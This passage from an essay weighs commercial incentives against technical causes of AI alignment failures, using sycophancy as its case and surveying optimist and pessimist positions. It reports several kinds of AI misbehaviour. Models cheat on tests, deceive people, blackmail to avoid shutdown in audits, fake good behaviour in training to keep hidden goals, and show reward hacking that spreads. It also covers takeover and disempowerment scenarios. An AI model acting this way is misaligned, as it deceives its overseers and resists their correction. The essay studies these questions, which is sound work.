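But incentives can cause failures even if some companies resist them. Suppose that six of ten companies with growth targets release a model that flatters users, and only two of ten similar companies without such targets do. Four companies resisted the pressure, but it still tripled the number that failed. To measure this effect, we would have to compare groups of companies under different incentives. Comparing companies under the same incentives would instead show how much of the cause lies in the company and how much in the market.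 The word "structural", used without qualification, doesn't distinguish between the two, which is the best reason to be dissatisfied with it.

The last objection is that incentives and algorithms interact, so nobody can add up their contributions. The formula from Shapira and colleagues shows why. Suppose a model praises a bad plan half the time before training, the reward favours praise by one point, and commercial pressure leads the developer to set the strength of optimisation at 2. Training then raises the rate of praise from 50% to 88%. The rate would stay at 50% if the developer either removed the bias from the reward or didn't optimise. Removing either cause prevents the whole increase of 38 percentage points, so their shares would add up to 200%. Gan's model of an AI race had a similar problem, since the contest's share of the risk depended on which cause Gan removed first.

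This objection defeats any claim that a failure is, say, 60% commercial. It doesn't affect the three questions, because each is about what would happen after a particular change, and the answers don't need to add up to 100%.

### Saying where the cause is

The narrow definition leaves out failures like NASA's, which recur despite having unrelated technical causes. The broad definition includes them, but it also groups mathematical results, such as the theorem about rare birthdays, with incentives, such as a manager's bonus. Under either definition, readers can't tell from the word "structural" alone who would have to act.

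The most informative wording states where each failure arises, what keeps it there, and how good the evidence is for each claim. The source can be the learning algorithm, a choice made in training, the company's organisation, the market or the law. For example, we could write that the flattery of April 2025 arose from a combination of training changes, and that it reached users because OpenAI's release process gave more weight to an A/B test than to its testers' unease. The evidence for both parts is good because it comes from the company itself. It is reasonable to suspect that a growth target would bring the flattery back, but nobody has shown this.

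Guessing needs a different description because it arises partly in pretraining and persists partly because of benchmarks that no single company controls. Researchers could work on the pretraining cause, and the people who run the benchmarks could change the scoring as soon as next month.

A headline or survey question may not have room for these longer descriptions. "Structural" can still be accurate there if the writer says where the cause lies, as in "structural in the learning algorithm" or "structural in the market". People who forecast how hard alignment will be need at least that much detail, because only a cause in the learning algorithm is direct evidence about the technical problem.

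## What this changes for optimists and pessimists about alignment

"Alignment is easy" can mean that researchers will find a way to make AI systems act as people intend. It can also mean that developers will use what the researchers find and go on using it. Evidence for the first claim is often taken to settle both, although a fix can exist without anyone using it. Written out, the chance of failure is

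*P(no fix) + P(fix) × P(not kept, given a fix)*

where a fix counts as kept only if every developer whose failure would matter goes on using it. "Failure" also has to mean one thing throughout a calculation, because the numbers for a flattering chatbot say little about the numbers for a disaster.

Suppose a technical optimist puts the chance that nobody finds a fix in time at 10%, and a technical pessimist puts it at 50%. Both think that if there is a fix, there is a 30% chance that developers won't keep it.

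| Outcome | Technical optimist | Technical pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody finds a fix | 10% | 50% |
| Someone finds a fix, but developers don't keep it | 27% | 15% |
| Total chance of failure | 37% | 65% |
| Total if the 30% halves | 23.5% | 57.5% |
| Total if the chance of finding no fix halves | 33.5% | 47.5% |

If better incentives halve the 30% chance that developers drop a known fix, the risk falls by 13.5 points for the optimist but only 7.5 for the pessimist, who thinks a fix is less likely to be found at all. Better research would help far more in the pessimist's case. So people who believe alignment is technically easy have more reason than most to care about commercial incentives.

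If five developers each have a 93% chance of keeping a fix, and they decide independently, the chance that all five keep it is only about 70%. So there can be a 30% chance that at least one drops the fix even if none of them is reckless. This matters for a failure that one careless developer could cause for everybody, but less for flattery, which mostly affects each company's own users.

### How hurry affects both chances

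The calculation treats the chance of finding a fix as separate from the chance of keeping it, but commercial pressure can change both. A company in a hurry is more likely to skip a slow safeguard and gives its researchers less time to invent one. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a pessimist's reply to an optimistic essay, argues that researchers can probably work out what is going on inside AI models eventually, but that this research is slow and will help only if it succeeds before the models become dangerous.

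Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks effort can greatly reduce the existential risk from misalignment. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he has written that political will for international coordination, together with heavy investment in safety work, could reduce it to 7%.

Suppose that less hurry halves the 30% and also reduces the chance of finding no fix by a fifth. The optimist's total falls from 37% to 21.8%, and the pessimist's from 65% to 49%. The pessimist's total now falls slightly more, by 16 points compared with 15.2. The optimist's greater reason to care about incentives therefore depends on treating the two chances as independent, which they probably aren't.

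Research can also affect adoption by finding fixes with few drawbacks for companies, since they have less reason to drop those. In the FIGS tests, for example, some instructions reduced flattery without making the model colder.

### Optimists about the technical problem

*AI is easy to control*, an influential optimistic essay published by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope in 2023, argued that developers have much more control over an AI model than parents have over a child. Developers can see and adjust every number inside the model, repeat an experiment as often as they like, and reset the model's memory in between. Belrose and Pope also expected each generation of controllable AI to help control the next.

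These claims are about finding a fix, and companies' incentives don't refute them. But Belrose and Pope also put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, objected that "there could be an easy technical solution, but people don't use it". Even if researchers were certain to find a fix, the total risk could be 1% only if the chance that somebody fails to use it and extinction follows were no more than 1%. Evidence about how well developers can control a model can't establish that limit, so the limit needs a separate argument.

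Byrnes gave both commercial and non-commercial reasons to expect that somebody would build an AI that ruthlessly pursues a goal. Some people want money or fame, but others think it is unethical to build only subservient AI, or want to see what happens. Better incentives for companies would therefore leave part of the problem in place. Belrose insisted in a reply comment that the technical arguments would hold for many kinds of AI besides language models, but did not address whether people would choose to build a ruthless one.

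Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that he became nervous in 2025 because models that had been through a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and deceiving people. He became more optimistic after Anthropic's later models did much better in automated audits. In these audits, one AI model tries to lure another into misbehaving, for example by saying it is about to be shut down, and a third judges the result. The scores improved from May to November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's best model.

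Leike reports that simple changes to the training data and rewards reduced "agentic misalignment", such as blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, to essentially zero on Anthropic's tests. Leike thinks little of this progress comes from models behaving well only because they recognise a test. When Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 better at recognising tests, the model also became less misaligned.

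This is good evidence that developers can fix faults they can see, though Leike calls the audits "very imperfect". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about six months later, so good audit scores did not mean the problem had gone away. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that more capable models have become better aligned, but argues that the improvement is too small for the higher stakes. If a model misbehaves half as often but each failure does three times as much harm, the expected harm rises by half.

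Leike does not claim that the hard part is over, since nobody yet knows how to align a model whose work people can't understand. The plan is to build an AI that does alignment research as well as people do, make it trustworthy, and let it work on the harder problem. The essay's conclusion is about adoption as much as research, since Leike warns that "knowing how to do it is not enough to win". Leike also mentions that it would be easy to train an equally capable evil version of Claude. Alignment achieved through small changes in training can be undone the same way.

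Leike's plan depends on how companies would use their automated researchers. In the comments on Byrnes's essay, Vladimir Nesov argued that AIs working on alignment would have to compete with equally fast AIs working on everything else. Greenblatt replied that the AIs working on alignment could still finish first if aligning AI takes less work than building an AI too powerful to control.

Either optimists or pessimists could be right, depending on how companies divide research between alignment and making AI more capable. Suppose that solving alignment takes a third as much research as building the uncontrollable AI. The alignment researchers finish first only if they make up more than a quarter of all the researchers. If they make up 5%, the share of computing power that Gan's model assigned to safety research, alignment would have to take less than a nineteenth as much research for them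 to finish first. A developer under pressure from rivals might be reluctant to move many of its best automated researchers away from improving its products.

### Optimists about markets and regulation

Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism is different because much of it depends on what companies will do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that market forces will be the main reason people stay in control of AI, since "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". They want regulation to cover cases where markets fail.

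They point out that companies in many industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, once competed by neglecting safety. They could do this because workers and customers bore the cost, and they say this competition ended once regulation made the companies bear that cost. Such regulation raises *s* in the earlier inequality.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo has been cautious and leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after the crash described earlier. They think poor safety helped cause these failures. But their sample is very small, and a regulator took away Cruise's licence, so the example supports markets combined with regulation more than markets alone.

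Narayanan and Kapoor contrast social media with cars. When a car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to a fault in the car and blame its maker. They can rarely do this when a social media feed causes harm. Harm from a chatbot's flattery is more like harm from a feed. A flattering chatbot could also pass the gradual testing that they expect to stop dangerous systems. In their example, a robot asked to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tries to steal them, so its developer shuts it down and redesigns it. But a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear may do better in a trial than one that doesn't.

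Their claim therefore holds for faults that buyers can see and dislike. For other faults, it also depends on a law or lawsuit making the company pay in time. They expect regulators to have time because people have been slow to adopt AI for consequential tasks. Personal advice may already be an exception, since ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users before California's companion chatbot law took effect. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan still considers the framework correct unless something such as recursive self-improvement makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones.

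### Pessimists who need a technical obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. On their view, training gives these systems drives that nobody chose, and a superintelligent system with such drives would kill everyone. The argument depends on a technical obstacle because it is meant to apply to careful developers as much as careless ones.

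If the chance of finding no fix is 95%, halving the 30% chance of not keeping one once found lowers the total risk by only 0.75 percentage points. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore consistent in asking governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, rather than asking for better incentives to build it safely. Competition still matters to their case because it is one reason somebody might build such a system at all. The formula omits that decision because it assumes developers go ahead.

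A fix also has to come in time. A developer that releases a flattering chatbot can retrain it, as OpenAI has done more than once. But with a sufficiently powerful AI, according to *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, "you die if you get it wrong". If that is right, a company's record of fixing faults after release is weak evidence that it could fix them beforehand. Optimists can answer that models improve gradually, so developers can practise on weaker ones.

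Hubinger's more moderate position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* also depends on there being a technical obstacle. Hubinger thinks current models are fairly well aligned, and doesn't expect developers to fail at removing faults that are easy to detect. That claim concerns whether developers will apply a fix as well as how hard the fix is. ChatGPT's record supports it only partly, since OpenAI's April 2025 repair left a milder form of flattery in place.

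Hubinger worries most about models trained to pursue goals in the world over long periods, as a company's chief executive does. Such training would reward a model for gathering resources and influence. A model that developed long-term goals might then behave well in training to preserve them, and because it would score well, training would not correct the goals. In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance that this kind of training would prove catastrophic at 20 to 25%. By November 2025, Hubinger thought developers had barely encountered the problem because they had done little training of this kind.

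The obstacle here is technical, but the argument begins with the commercial premise that a model able to run a business would be worth a great deal of money. A developer could avoid this particular danger by not training models on such tasks, but it would give up that money. So even a pessimist who blames the learning algorithm may rely on incentives to explain why anyone would run the dangerous training.

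### Pessimists who rely on competition

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) contains both a technical argument and one about incentives. Christiano fears that training will happen to favour systems that seek influence, because seeking influence helps them score well. He also fears that society will use AI to get more and more of whatever it can measure, while the things it can't measure suffer. This second failure doesn't require any model to have a hidden goal. A small example would be a company that raises return visits while its users stop apologising to their friends.

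In a 2021 essay on multipolar failure (failure in a world with many powerful AI systems), Andrew Critch gives competition a larger role. He imagines companies handing over more and more of their work to AI because those that do outcompete the rest. Eventually the companies mostly serve one another, and people lose control of the economy. Replacing any one company or system would not help, because another would take its place.

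Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because people shop and vote, and partly because they depend on people's work. People might therefore lose influence if AI replaced that work. A state funded mainly by taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to listen to them. It would have much less reason if it were funded by taxes on AI profits. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to those that didn't, and the winners could use their wealth to shape the law. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is "not sufficient".

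This argument doesn't fit the formula, because people could lose influence even if researchers found a fix and every developer kept it. To include it, we would have to add

*P(fix) × P(kept, given a fix) × P(failure anyway)*

In the technical optimist's case, there is a 63% chance that somebody finds a fix and developers keep it. If one in ten of those cases still ended badly, the total chance of a bad outcome would rise from 37% to 43.3%. So someone could accept all of Leike's evidence and still be a pessimist.

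Arguments from competition are also vulnerable, because they require the pressure to be strong enough to defeat every attempt to resist it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might keep a good income through government redistribution or share ownership, but they expect companies to use their growing economic power against rules that protect human labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. The pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, too short to show whether companies or governments could sustain a longer one.

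### What flattery is evidence of

Developers know how to reduce sycophancy. That is a good reason to think faults of this kind can be fixed, but not that companies will fix them, so optimists would be mistaken to dismiss the problem. If anything, the easier the fix, the more we can learn about a company from a fault that persists, because we can rule out difficulty as the explanation. This is harder to argue for subtler kinds of flattery, since there is no reliable way to detect them yet.

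The proof by Shapira and colleagues implies that if a developer rewards flattery, we would expect the model to flatter whether or not it has a hidden goal. A pessimist would therefore be mistaken to treat sycophancy as evidence that learning algorithms produce hidden goals.

Evidence should change our minds only if it is more likely under one explanation than under another. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that training has given a model a hidden goal of winning approval, and we expect a model trained on users' ratings to flatter people 90% of the time with or without that goal. Seeing it flatter someone should leave our estimate at 20%. Now suppose the model flatters only when there are signs that the user can rate the answer, a pattern we would expect in 30% of models with the hidden goal and 5% of models without it. Seeing that pattern should raise our estimate to 60%.

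Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, described the underlying worry in a comment on Byrnes's essay. During training, a happy user and a press of the thumbs-up button may always go together. A model that knows about the button could come to value either one, and Marks thought it was not obvious which. Researchers would need to separate the two, for example by giving a model a way to get the rating without helping the user. Ordinary flattery doesn't separate them, because it often both pleases the user and earns the rating.

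Reward hacking is better evidence for the pessimists. Hubinger reports that some models that learned to cheat during training then misbehaved much more widely, although nobody had trained them to. Researchers have begun to find ways to prevent this. If they don't fully succeed, a commercial failure, such as leaving a known form of cheating in training to save time, could lead to a technical one, in which the model misbehaves in other ways too.

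### Whether fear of catastrophe is enough

A serious objection is that how companies handle flattery is a bad guide to how they would handle a catastrophic danger. Flattery may bring in revenue, and much of its harm falls on strangers. Nobody profits from a disaster that destroys the company and kills its staff, so a developer should be far more willing to keep a fix that prevents such a disaster than a fix that reduces flattery.

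The training delays of 2026 give this reply some support, because they cost OpenAI and Anthropic more than it would have cost to make a chatbot less flattering by changing its instructions.

However, a company can't lose more than everything it has. Suppose that hurrying adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $500 trillion. The expected harm is $5 trillion, but a developer worth $1 trillion would count only $10 billion of that, or 0.2%. If hurrying is worth $50 billion to the company, it hurries. Its managers may also weigh the risk to themselves and their families, and most of them presumably care about other people too, so the true share is higher. But it would have to reach 1%, five times as much, before the company slowed down.

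The share falls further if the company expects a rival to create the same danger anyway, because slowing down then does less to reduce the danger. This is why firms in several of the race models described earlier race even though a catastrophe would ruin them. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise a related exception to their optimism. They write that the eventual failure of a careless company is little comfort if the company "might take down civilization with it".

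Companies also get less feedback about catastrophic risks than about flattery. Customers complained about ChatGPT's flattery within hours, and managers could see they had made a mistake. A developer that takes a 1% risk of catastrophe will usually see nothing go wrong, and may conclude that the precaution it skipped was unnecessary, as NASA did with the damaged O-rings. Managers can also sincerely disagree about whether the risk is 1% or close to zero, and those who believe it's close to zero will be more willing to go ahead.

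Fear of catastrophe probably makes developers more careful about catastrophic risks than about flattery, but not as careful as everyone else would want.
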